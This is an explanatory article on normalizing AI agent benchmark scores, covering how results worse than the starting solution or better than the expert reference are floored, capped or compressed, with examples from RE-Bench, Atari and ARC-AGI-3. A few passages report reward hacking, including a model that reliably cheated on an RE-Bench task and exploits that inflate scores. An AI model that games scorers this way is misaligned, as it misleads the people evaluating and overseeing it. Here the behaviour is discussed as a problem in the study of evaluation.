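# Optimization scores below the starting solution or above the expert reference

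## What do scores below 0 and above 1 mean?

Many tests of AI agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own, running code and reading the results) ask the agent to improve something that already works, such as a slow program, a badly tuned model or a clumsy circuit layout. These tasks have no answer key, so the agent instead gets a way to measure its result, such as running time, error or share of games won. To put different tasks on one scale, test designers convert each measurement to a normalized score. The starting solution given to the agent scores 0, an expert's reference solution scores 1, and other results fall proportionally on the scale set by those two points.

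A score below 0 means the agent made the program slower than the starting solution, and a score above 1 means it beat the expert reference. Anyone who publishes an average over many tasks has to decide whether to include scores like −3 and 1.6 unchanged, clip them to 0 and 1, or exclude them.

### The formula

normalized score = (result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

The score's numerator is the agent's improvement over the starting solution, and its denominator is the expert's improvement over that same solution. A score of 0.5 therefore means the agent achieved half of the expert's improvement, not half of the expert's performance.

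Suppose a script runs for 300 seconds and an engineer's version runs for 100. An agent whose script takes 150 seconds scores (150 − 300) ÷ (100 − 300), which is −150 ÷ −200, or 0.75. An agent whose script takes 60 seconds scores 1.2. One whose script takes 360 seconds, slower than the original, scores 60 ÷ −200, or −0.3. The same formula works whether lower or higher is better, because the minus signs cancel when lower is better. An accuracy task with a start of 60% and a reference of 80% gives the same three scores for results of 75%, 84% and 54%. Some designers flip the metric first. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on adjusting the training settings of 30 machine-learning projects, orients every metric so that larger is better and then applies the same formula.

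In the invented task, the score can't exceed 1.5 because no script can run in less than zero seconds, but it has no lower limit. For example, a script that takes 3,000 seconds scores −13.5.

The score also depends on which quantity goes into the formula. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document released with that AI model, reports a run that cut a script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It describes this as double the human baseline score, but double is the ratio of the two runtimes. The formula gives 1.23 when applied to seconds and 1.60 when applied to the logarithm of the runtime.

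The formula is older than AI agents of this kind. Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games use it with a random player at 0 and a human player at 1, as *ANO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains. The meaning of a score above 1 depends on what the test puts at 1. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of test environments for AI-driven discovery, 1 stands for the best result known to be attainable, so a higher score would set a record. In *RSIGym* (2026), which tests how far AI can improve an AI system, 1 stands for a perfect system, so no score can be higher. *OR-License* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, divides the agent's result by the expert's without using a starting solution, so 1 still means a match with the expert but 0 no longer means "no improvement".

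### What lies behind a low score

In the simplest case, a score below 0 means the solution is valid but worse than the starting one. A score of −0.3 on the invented script, for example, means that the program works but runs 20% slower than before. Broken, missing and disqualified solutions can all get the same or a similar score, depending on scoring conventions that can't be inferred from the number.

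Turning negative scores into 0 can hide the difference between a valid solution that is worse than the starting one and a solution that is unusable. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a test built on professional engineering software, includes a task on a surface in the 3D sculpting program ZBrush. The initial surface has a quality score of 0.880. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a valid surface of lower quality, which scored 0.804. Qwen3.8 Flash produced a surface with a similar error (0.181, compared with 0.151 for Gemini's), but it scored 0 because overlapping triangles and several heights at the same point made it unusable. This task scores quality directly. On tasks that measure improvement over an initial design, *EngiWorld* uses the normalization formula and turns every negative value into 0. Under that rule, both surfaces would have scored 0.

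Such zeros are common. Of 231 runs on EngiWorld's design-optimization tasks, 169 scored 0, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of these failures to designs that broke an engineering constraint. Some designs missed narrowly. In one run, the surface covered 94.75% of the required grid, and the minimum was 98%. Most of these zeros therefore don't mean that the design was no better than the starting solution.

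When an agent submits nothing, the designers have to choose a score. *RSIGym* counts a missing result as zero on the raw scale, before normalization. Suppose the initial system solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks. If every result then went missing, the normalized score would be (0 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or −1.5. Assigning a normalized 0 instead is much more lenient, because it scores a missing result the same as the unchanged starting solution. *OR-License* has a separate average that leaves out problems for which the agent delivered no feasible solution. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on finding good settings for a system by trial and measurement, carries the last best result forward when a run stops early.

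An average score often doesn't show that runs were disqualified. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, looks for reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting the scorer or breaking the task's rules instead of doing the task. According to a note in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the organisation excludes the successful reward hacks it finds from its reported results. A designer could equally give such a run a 0, which would change the average.

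Whether negative scores appear depends on which result counts. Huai and colleagues give each agent five rounds of changes and score the state after the last, so an agent can find an improvement and then lose it. Under this rule, a standard tuning algorithm called TPE averaged −0.113 over the 30 tasks. Chen and colleagues score the best result found so far, with 0 set at the best of the initial measurements given to every method. No score can then fall below 0, however many bad settings an agent tries, so the absence of negative scores does not show that agents did no damage along the way.

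### What lies behind a high score

Ideally, a score above 1 means that the agent found a better method than the expert did. Readers tend to assume this explanation, but it needs to be checked against three others.

A score above 1 may reflect a modest reference solution, such as one from an expert who spent an afternoon on the task or stopped at the first decent idea. When the expert barely improved on the starting solution, small changes produce large scores, because the formula divides by the expert's improvement. With a starting accuracy of 70.0% and a reference of 70.5%, an agent that reaches 71.5% scores 3, and one that falls to 69.0% scores −2. Random variation between training runs could produce either result. Huai and colleagues limit each task's score to the range from −1 to 1 to reduce the weight of tasks whose starting and reference results are close together.

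Testers often let an agent try the same task k times and report only the highest score, a practice called best-of-k, which gives luck a larger role. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 half-hour attempts at each task and the automatic scorer picked the best. If a single attempt has a 2% chance of beating the reference solution, 128 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one that does. The winning solution may be real and useful to someone who needs only one good program, but its score is a poor guide to what the agent will do on its next try. Best-of-k also makes low scores rarer. If half of all attempts leave the program worse than it was, the best of eight independent attempts will be worse than the start about once in 256 times.

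The last possibility is that the solution exploited the scorer and got a high score without completing the task. The disqualified results on the previous pages did the same, but here no one has caught the exploit yet. An exploit can produce a score of 1.3 as easily as 30, so the size of a score doesn't show whether the scorer was exploited.

### RE-Bench

The best-studied example of such a scale is RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), which METR built to measure how far AI agents can automate AI research. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, including speeding up code for a graphics processor and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Binksmith and colleagues count two tasks that measure runtime, three that measure a loss (an error the agent should reduce) and two that measure a win rate. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the starting code's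 performance is scored as 0, a baseline set by human experts is scored as 1, and METR averages the normalized scores over the tasks.

METR also had people attempt the RE-Bench tasks, which gives an unusually clear idea of how good a score of 1 is. The participants were skilled engineers from METR's professional network, applicants who had passed a screening, and graduate students in machine learning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they had a fixed eight hours and were told to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools, so their scores may overstate what people can do alone.

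*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario project, reports a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, with an eight-hour 90th percentile of about 1.22. Binksmith and colleagues give the same eight-hour figures but a lower two-hour median of 0.05. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of the seven tasks, which might explain the difference, but then one would expect the eight-hour figures to differ too. In both reports, people make most of their progress after the second hour.

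A score of 1 is higher than a skilled person typically achieves, though writers often call it the human baseline because a human expert wrote the reference solution. In a full working day, the typical skilled person got about two thirds of the way there. Roughly one attempt in ten reached 1.22 or more, with no reason to suspect anything but good work and some luck. The best of eight human attempts averages 1.27, according to Binksmith and colleagues. Agents have since averaged above 1 as well.

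The estimated ceilings, meaning the best scores that seem attainable on each task, run from 1.25 to 2.53 in Epoch AI's list, all above the expert reference's score of 1, with an average of 1.82. Binksmith and colleagues explain that these are guesses at what a person could reach in a week, so a longer effort might score higher. Lifland and Jurkovic leave two tasks out of their analysis, one because attempts succeed by luck often enough to make best-of-k misleading, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

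### Four ways to treat the ends

A designer who keeps the normalized score and wants an average has four basic options. The first is to leave both ends open and use every score as it stands. A floor counts every score below a set value, usually 0, as that value. A cap counts every score above a set value, usually 1, as that value. A clamp applies both a floor and a cap. The invented script, with its starting runtime of 300 seconds and reference runtime of 100, scores as follows under each option.

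| Treatment | 360 seconds | 150 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends open | −0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Floor at 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Cap at 1 | −0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Clamp to 0–1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

Existing tests use several of these approaches. Atari researchers have commonly set no upper limit. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports a mean of 9,620% of the human score over 57 games but a median of 1,146%, so a minority of enormous scores must be raising the mean. *RSIGym* sets no lower limit, and since a perfect system scores 1, the possible losses can be much larger than the possible gains. If the initial system solves 80% of a benchmark, the score can rise to at most 1 but can fall to −4. Gao and colleagues clamp scores to the range from 0 to 1. AgentHPOBench clamps them to the range from −1 to 1, which distinguishes a worse result from an unchanged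 one but not a bad result from a disastrous one. Three of the agents averaged exactly −1.000 on its two graph-learning tasks, so they hit the lower limit on both.

Chen and colleagues compress scores at the top of the scale instead of capping them. On tasks with no known best solution, their reference is the result of a standard optimization algorithm. Matching it earns 0.6, and beyond that point the score rises more and more slowly towards 1. An agent with twice the reference's improvement gets 0.91. Better results therefore always score higher, but no single task can dominate the average.

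## Should a result worse than the starting solution count as zero?

The simplest argument for a floor at 0 is that nobody has to use a bad solution. An engineer who asks an agent to speed up a 300-second script and gets back one that takes 360 seconds can keep using the old one. The attempt took some time and computing, but the engineer's script is no slower than before. The attempt should therefore get the score of the better script. Since the old script scores 0, that is max(0, score).

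Counting a result worse than the starting solution as zero also limits how much one disastrous run can affect the average. Normalized scores often have no lower limit, so a single very bad score can outweigh many good ones. If nine runs score 0.8 and a tenth slows the script to 3,000 seconds and scores −13.5, the average is −0.63, which isn't close to any of the ten scores. *NatureBench* (2026), which asks coding agents to match results published in Nature-family journals, has this problem because it sets 0 at the published result and has no lower limit. Most scores are modestly below 0, but a few tasks have such extreme negative scores that all twelve agents have means far below their medians. The benchmark therefore relies mainly on how often an agent matches or clearly beats the published result, and uses the median as a supplement.

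### The 2024 test of o1

In December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a floor for the statistical reason when it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's model o1 before release. The American team used nine of the 13 machine-learning tasks in MLAgentBench, leaving out four that had little or no starter code, and gave each model ten attempts at each task (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

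On the team's scale, 0% was the performance of the starter code or, if there was none, of a simple baseline such as a constant prediction. A score of 100% matched the best human score on a public leaderboard or, if there was none, the best value the metric allows. The team clamped all scores to between 0% and 100% to reduce the influence of outliers, which were usually submissions much worse than the baseline. An attempt that ended without a submission also got 0%.

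o1 averaged 47.7% per attempt, about the same as the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (48.6%) and o1-preview (48.7%). Taking only the best of ten attempts at each task raised o1's average to 81.0%. (The results table has only eight tasks, without the one on house prices, and the averages match those eight.)

The models are old, but their scores still show what information is lost when results below the starting solution count as zero. On a task of classifying film reviews, GPT-4o averaged 17.4%, with a standard error of 11.6 points. Two attempts at 87% and eight at 0% would produce these figures, and any other mix that fits must also have most attempts at or near 0%. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether those attempts produced no submission, a classifier slightly worse than the starter code, or one that no longer worked at all.

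### When the user cannot see the loss

Setting a floor at 0 in effect selects the better of the starting solution and the new one, which requires knowing both true scores. Anyone can get these scores for the slow script by timing both versions, but for many other tasks, nobody knows the true score when the choice has to be made.

One of RE-Bench's tasks, the Scaling Law Experiment, hides the score from the agent. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore scores it differently from other tasks. Google normally simulates 16 two-hour attempts at a task by drawing samples of 16 from 24 runs, and it records the highest score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment it averages the scores instead, because an agent that can't see its scores can't choose its best attempt. The same reasoning counts against treating results worse than the starting solution as zero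 on this task, since the agent also can't tell whether its new solution is better than the starting one.

Users more often have partial information about a solution's quality than none. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, each with a working starting solution and most with provided test cases, and scored the finished work on hidden cases. On the 21 tasks where work could be scored on both sets of cases, scores averaged 18 points lower (out of 100) on the hidden ones. The benchmark clamps its scores, so this gap leaves out any loss below the starting solution. In software engineering, one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. A user with only the provided cases would have had no reason to reject that work. On a task about detecting faults in machine bearings, every solution scored perfectly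 on the provided data, so a user couldn't have used those scores to choose between versions.

Cole and colleagues also tested something close to the discard rule. They gave agents one more hour on finished work in two tasks, concrete building design and page layout. Some agents got a neutral instruction. The others had to compare every new version with the finished one on the provided cases, and keep the finished one unless a change improved the score. These agents resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but their scores were no better (a difference of −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7). In nearly nine out of ten runs that ended worse than they began, the score on the provided cases had stayed level or risen, so the agents were following the rule but relying on misleading evidence. The experiment covers only two tasks,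 and it started from well-developed solutions, which probably makes regressions more likely than starting from weak ones would.

Scores on the provided cases are still useful. When Cole and colleagues used them to pick one of eight attempts, the hidden score was 6.4 points higher than with a random pick, about half the gain possible from picking by hidden score. That share was 71% in physical engineering and 34% in software. If spotting regressions works about as well as choosing among attempts, users can avoid perhaps half of the losses that a floor of zero assumes they avoid entirely.

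Finding out whether a solution is worse can also take a lot of time and compute. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research repository, guided by a quick approximate measure. Scoring the result properly then takes a new training run of up to twelve hours. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Research Preference Models* that evaluating candidate solutions in frontier machine learning can take days of GPU time, so they built a system that predicts which candidates are worth running. When evaluation takes this long, a bad solution uses up time and compute even if the user then discards it.

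### Three outcomes with the same score

Even when a bad result is easy to discard, a floor of zero gives the same score to an agent that left the system alone, one that made it slightly worse and one that wrecked it. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the value of one file to a user who checks it, but it is a problem if the score is meant to help someone decide how closely to supervise the agent.

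A floor at the starting solution would have hidden large differences among the results reported by Chi and colleagues. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the algorithm already in the repository, and all 124 would have scored 0. Nineteen of these produced no model, and the other 105 produced a model worse than the original algorithm's. Some were barely worse. On a task of training an image generator, one submission had an aesthetic score of 5.82, compared with 5.84 for the original. Others were much worse. On a task of training an agent to solve puzzles, the original algorithm produced a model that solved 17% of the test problems, while one submission's model solved 4.3% and another's solved none.

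A scale with no floor can also hide regressions. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, divides the agent's result by the best published one. Many of its best-of-3 scores are below the score of the baseline method that came with the task, but they look like near-successes because they are above 0.9.

### Missing and invalid results

The discard argument also supports giving 0 to an agent that submits nothing, which was US AISI's rule, because the user still has the starting solution. If negative scores count in full, however, the rule rewards agents for not submitting, since no submission gets 0 and a small regression gets −0.2. This incentive makes sense for an agent that knows its work is bad and deliberately holds it back. But a program that crashed before it could submit gets the same 0 without having shown any such judgement.

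Penalizing missing results can make an invalid submission score better than a valid one. *NatureBench* counts a task without a valid score as −1 when it averages over all tasks, but a valid result could score −5. OWE-Bench gives missing, invalid or rule-breaking work the lowest reward and the starting solution a higher one, but its normalization then turns everything at or below the starting solution into 0. Penalizing rule-breaking also depends on someone detecting it first.

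Leaving missing results out of the average makes unreliable agents look better. Tests taken before and after a physics course have the same problem. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide to measuring how much students learn, reports the criticism that a course looks more effective if most of its weakest students drop out before the second test. At some community colleges, as many as half do. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests agents on medical machine-learning tasks, gives two averages, one with a penalty for invalid runs and one over the valid runs alone. It also counts negative scores on its sequential-prediction task as 0.

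*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives failed and invalid submissions a 0 and publishes the share of valid submissions next to the average. The share matters because agents can have similar averages for different reasons. An agent that used gpt-oss-120b and had a single try at a solution averaged 0.16, and one that used GPT-4o and could revise its work averaged 0.18. The first produced a valid submission in 32.5% of runs and the second in 79.5%. Dividing each average by its share gives a rough score for valid work of 0.49 for the gpt-oss agent and 0.23 for the GPT-4o agent, so the gpt-oss agent failed more often but did better when its submission was valid.

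### Alternatives to a floor

Designers have several ways to limit the effect of disastrous runs without counting every regression as 0. An invented example makes them easier to compare. An image classifier sorts pictures into ten equally common categories, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The starting solution is 60% accurate, and the expert's reference solution is 80% accurate. An agent makes four attempts, which reach 76%, 60% (it changed nothing), 56% and 10%.

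| Rule | 76% | 60% | 56% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Keep negative scores | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.475 |
| Guessing at 0, start at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.253 |
| Separate scale for losses | 0.80 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.83 | −0.025 |
| Compression, E/(2−E) | 0.67 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.005 |
| Worst observed result at 0 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.473 |

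The 60% column gives the score an agent would get for leaving the classifier alone. The agent's average is higher than that with a floor, with guessing at 0 and, very narrowly, with compression. It is not higher under the other three rules, although the four attempts are the same.

**Keeping negative scores** adds no assumptions and preserves all the information, but a single wrecked classifier determines the average. The other three attempts average 0.2. The penalty also grows as the expert's improvement over the starting solution shrinks. If the reference solution reached 70%, the same wrecked classifier would score −5.

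**A lower anchor** gives the scale a fixed point below the starting solution. Chi and colleagues use three anchors. A model that carries no information about the task, such as one that guesses, scores 0. The algorithm already in the repository scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1, though the table instead puts the expert's reference solution at 1. The score rises linearly between adjacent anchors. One reason for this design is that the scores could also be used to train agents, and training works better if a near miss scores higher than a total failure.

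The drawback is that the position of the middle anchor is arbitrary, yet it determines how much a loss counts relative to a gain. On a task of training a model to judge which of two answers is better, guessing gets 50%, the original algorithm 74.9% and a perfect model 100%. With the original algorithm placed at 0.1, losing one percentage point lowers the score by 0.004 and gaining one raises it by 0.036, so a gain counts about nine times as much as an equal loss. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which also tests whether agents can improve machine-learning methods, puts its middle anchor, the best human baseline, at 50 on a scale that ends at 100. In the invented example, moving the starting solution from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the agent's average from 0.253 to 0.465. The agent then scores below the 0.5 it would get for doing nothing, whereas its original average was well above the 0.1 for doing nothing.

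A lower anchor also moves the floor down without removing it. One submission on the answer-judging task got 38.3%, worse than guessing, and scored 0, the same as an attempt that produced no model. Some tasks have no obvious anchor. For example, it is hard to say what an uninformative version of a slow script would be.

**A separate scale for losses** comes from physics education. Teachers there often divide a student's improvement by the improvement that was still possible: (second score − first score) ÷ (100 − first score). This "normalized gain" has the same form as the normalized score, with a perfect test replacing the expert's solution, and the same long negative tail. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* (2018), a study of anxiety among physics students, works out when an individual's value falls below −1. A student who drops from 90 to 70 gets −2, although the maximum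 is 1.

Some education researchers set a floor of zero on learning gains. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) sets out a version of the formula that gives 0 to every student who did not improve. *An educational intervention to promote a culture of gender equity*, a pilot study with brain-injury patients and their caregivers, replaced negative gains with zero. The discard argument can't justify a floor here, because a student who leaves a course more confused than before can't go back to the earlier state. Another possible justification is that some losses aren't real. PhysPort cites research that found losses to be fairly common but could not determine whether students had unlearned something or had guessed right the first time.

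*Normalized change* (Marx and Cummings, 2007) proposes dividing a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. The student who drops from 90 to 70 loses 20 of a possible 90 points, so the result is −0.22 instead of −2, and no result can fall below −1. The method leaves out students who score 0 or 100 on both tests. The table applies the same idea to the classifier by dividing losses by the 60 points that the starting solution had to lose, while still dividing gains by the expert's 20-point improvement.

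The drawback is that losses and gains no longer cancel out. A student who rises from 60 to 80 gets +0.5, and one who falls from 80 to 60 gets −0.25. A student who does both gets a total of +0.25 despite ending back at 60. The method also needs a largest possible loss. That exists for accuracy, which can't fall below zero, but not for running time, since a script can always get slower.

**Compression** can limit negative scores without a known worst case. Hydrologists judge models of river flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, E. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always predicting the average flow scores 0, and there is no lower limit. To average E over many rivers, some hydrologists use E/(2−E), which keeps the order of the models but never falls below −1. This formula would change the classifier's score from −2.5 to −0.56, and the score of the script that slowed to 3,000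 seconds from −13.5 to −0.87.

Positive scores below 1 shrink too, so an agent that achieves half of the expert's improvement gets 0.33 instead of 0.5. A more serious problem is that a normalized score, unlike E, can exceed 1. A score of 1.5 would become 3, a score of 2 would require dividing by zero, and anything higher would become negative. Designers can avoid this by compressing only the negative scores, but then a small loss counts about half as much as an equally small gain. Compression also brings very bad scores close together, so −13.5 and −50 become −0.87 and −0.96.

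**Lupidi and colleagues use the worst observed result as zero.** Their benchmark, AIRS-Bench, doesn't give agents a starting solution, so its scale has no natural zero. On each task, the worst valid result from any tested agent scores 0 and the best published result scores 1. Before normalizing, they take a logarithm of the distance to a perfect result, so cutting the remaining error to a tenth always raises the score on a given task by the same amount. The agents used to set the scale can't get negative scores.

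If the worst observed result counts as zero, the zero depends on which attempts are included. In the invented example, the unchanged classifier scores 0.54 because another attempt fell to 10%. Without that attempt, the worst result would be 56%, and the unchanged classifier would score 0.12. One very bad run therefore raises the score of almost every other run. This complicates comparisons over time. The best agents of Lupidi and colleagues averaged 0.40 in February 2026. Later that year, Foster and colleagues reported averages of up to 0.729 on the same tasks, also using the worst observed score as zero. The two figures are directly comparable only if both studies used the same worst results.

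**Reporting regressions separately** leaves the average unchanged and adds a count of the regressions. For the classifier, a designer who uses a floor would publish an average of 0.2 and note that two of the four attempts made it worse. Chi and colleagues similarly report the 124 results below the original algorithm alongside a mean score of 0.166.

A count of regressions is easy to understand, and one bad run can't dominate it, but it treats all regressions alike. The image generator that scored 5.82 instead of 5.84 counts as much as the puzzle solver that stopped solving puzzles. A difference as small as 0.02 may be random variation. If so, an agent that changes nothing important would appear to cause a regression about half the time. Designers can reduce this problem by measuring the starting solution several times and counting only results clearly below its usual range. They can also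 count severe regressions separately, such as classifiers that do no better than guessing.

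## Should a result better than the expert's be capped?

The main argument for a floor at 0 is that an engineer can ignore a script that got slower. No similar argument supports a cap at 1, because nobody has a reason to ignore a script that beats the expert's. Designers who cap scores worry that one very high score will make up for several failures in the average, or that an agent will gain too much by exploiting a scorer.

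### The case for a cap

Suppose a test has five tasks. One agent matches the expert on all of them and averages 1.0. Another scores 6 on one task and 0 on the other four, and averages 1.2. Anyone who wants an agent that can do an expert's work on all five tasks would pick the first, but the second has the higher average. Capping each task's score at 1 keeps the first agent's average at 1.0 and lowers the second's to 0.2.

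This argument depends on what the test is for. A cap would be a mistake if the five tasks were scripts running on the same computers and the score counted hours saved, because one huge saving could outweigh four failures. But the scores are normalized, so a 6 means six times the expert's improvement, which is trivial if the expert barely improved on the starting solution. An uncapped average treats that 6 as equal to a 6 on any other task.

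A cap also limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting the scorer. On a test with seven tasks, such as RE-Bench, an undetected exploit that scores 30 adds 4.3 to the average, or 0.14 if scores are capped at 1. The exploit still scores the same as a real solution that matches the expert's, so a cap doesn't replace checking for cheating.

### The case against a cap

With a cap at 1, an agent that cuts the invented script's runtime from 300 seconds to 100 gets the same score as one that cuts it to 60 or to 10. Once agents beat the expert on most tasks, their averages cluster just below 1 and stop rising. A reader then can't tell whether the agents have stopped improving or the cap is keeping their scores from rising.

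A cap at 1 also treats the expert's solution as the best possible one, which it usually isn't. In RE-Bench, some people beat the expert's solution within a working day, so the cap would lower some human engineers' scores too.

Capping also biases averages downwards when results vary. An agent that scores 0.7 on one attempt and 1.3 on the next is as good as the expert on average, but with a cap it averages 0.85. A capped average reaches 1 only if every result does, so an agent can be better than the expert overall and still appear slightly worse.

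### Atari and the human-normalized score

AI researchers have already debated this question for the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 Atari 2600 games used to test game-playing programs. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while scores in Chopper Command go up to 999,900 (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). An average of raw points would mostly reflect games like Chopper Command, so researchers use the human-normalized score, which applies the usual formula with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%.

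Normalizing scores solves the problem of units, but a few games still dominate the mean. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues point out in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) that the human player did badly at a few games, including Crazy Climber, James Bond and Video Pinball. Programs can easily get huge normalized scores on those games.

On other games, even perfect play scores only slightly above the human. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists Skiing scores of −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human player and −3,272 for a perfect run, so perfect play has a human-normalized score of 108%. On Beam Rider, the agent MuZero scored 27,469%. In a mean over 57 games, that result adds 482 percentage points, while going from random to perfect play at Skiing adds less than 2.

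Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, therefore reported a capped score as well:

capped score = max(min(score, 1), 0)

"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" caps each game's score at the human level and raises negative scores to 0. The paper argues that this measures general performance better because it emphasizes games where an agent is still worse than the human. The choice determines whether the paper's own agent, Agent57, looks better or worse than MuZero.

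| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human | 57 of 57 | 51 of 57 |

MuZero had the highest mean and median of the six agents in the comparison, but the lowest capped mean. Its capped mean implies that it averaged only about 4% on the six games where it didn't beat the human. On one of them, Venture, it did no better than random play. Agent57 beat the human on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. Beating the human on Skiing was arguably the hardest part of the achievement, but it barely raised the uncapped mean.

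Fan objects that a capped score of 100% shows that an agent has passed the human but not by how much. Agent57's capped score can't rise, however much the agent improves. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that 100% doesn't mark the end of Atari research and that MuZero's results show how much better Agent57's average could be. They also published every agent's score on every game, so readers don't have to rely on either average.

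### World records as the new 100%

A cap at 100% is informative only while 100% is hard to reach, which was no longer true on Atari. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) had already converted human world records for 58 games to the usual scale, where they had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%, so it looked superhuman on that scale even though it was far behind the best human players.

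Researchers disagree on how to describe the player whose score defines 100%. Hafner and colleagues describe a professional gamer, Fan describes an average human, and Toromanoff and colleagues describe a beginner.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using the world record as 100% instead. The table illustrates this with the game Breakout. Its percentages are approximate because they are based on rounded points from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

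| Player | Points | Old scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Human player | 30 | 100% | 3% |
| PPO | 299 | 1,100% | 34% |
| Dreamer | 384 | 1,400% | 44% |
| MuZero | 799 | 2,800% | 92% |
| World record | 864 | 3,100% | 100% |

With a cap at the old human score, all three agents would get 100%. On the record scale, their scores differ clearly and none reaches a cap at 100%. Rainbow's published results fell to a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1% on the record scale, with only two games above the record. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reports that the agent with a mean of 9,620% on the old scale beat only 22 world records.

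Using human records as the reference exposed another limit on scores. Most researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes, while people had set their records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never loses, so its score depends mainly on how long it may play. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that several agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. The time limit had unintentionally capped their scores, making strong agents look equal.

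They therefore extended the limit to 100 hours and ended any game that went five minutes without a reward. An agent that never loses could now collect up to 200 times as many points as in half an hour, and one such game could dominate the mean. To prevent this, they capped scores on some games at 200% of the record.

Later accounts broaden this rule. Fan gives it as max(min(score, 2), 0), applied to every game. The 2019 paper applies the 200% cap only to games with unlimited time and score, and only when calculating the mean. An agent that tripled the record in any other game would score 300% under the original rule but 200% under Fan's.

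Hafner and colleagues went further and capped every game's score at the record itself. They argued that a few games where agents easily outdo people still dominate the mean on the record scale. The cap lowered the mean of their own agent, DreamerV2, from 0.44 to 0.28, while the means of the four older agents stayed the same to two decimal places. DreamerV2 remained in first place, but with a much smaller lead.

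The same cap lowers mean scores more as agents improve. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, published a little over two years later, the cap roughly halves the means of both leading agents, from 66% to 34% for MuZero and from 74% to 38% for Dreamer. A designer who picks a cap because few results reach it will probably have to revisit the choice.

There is also some doubt about what very high Atari scores measure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of 17 games, most of them simplified. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the cars don't move. Every type of agent did markedly worse overall on the altered games, although one type, IMPALA, still averaged above the human level. In Pong, agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead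 of the ball. These results are a reason not to read a score of 2,800% as 28 times a person's skill, but they are a weak argument for a cap, because an agent that relies on such a shortcut would still get the full 100% under a cap.

### ARC-AGI-3: a cap just above the human

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has a cap slightly above human performance. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. There is no starting solution to improve. A level that the player doesn't finish scores 0, and a finished level scores according to how few actions it took:

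level score = (human's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for each level at 115%. The score compares the agent's action count with that of the median player among those who finished the level on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions as this player gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent reaches the 115% cap with only a small advantage. The ratio needs to be √1.15, or about 1.072, which means the agent takes about 7% fewer actions than the human. If the human took 20 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 19 scores 111%, and one that takes 18 or fewer scores 115%.

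*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives a slightly different formula, which caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it. A level score could then reach 132%, which would take 13% fewer actions than the human used. The formula is probably a mistake, since the paper's text also gives 115% as the highest level score.

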